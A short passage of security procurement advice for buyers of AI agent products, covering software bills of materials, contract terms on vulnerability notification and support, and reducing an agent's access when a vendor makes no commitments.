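For the last question, the joint guidance recommends asking for a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. It would help with a flaw in LiteLLM or an MCP kit, but not with a mistake that several vendors made independently, such as Plugin4Shell.

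The buyer should write the notification period and support dates into the contract, along with the vendor's duty to cooperate in an investigation. A small company may not be able to change a large vendor's terms, but it can still compare the answers with the vendor's past advisories and give the agent less access if the vendor won't commit to anything.
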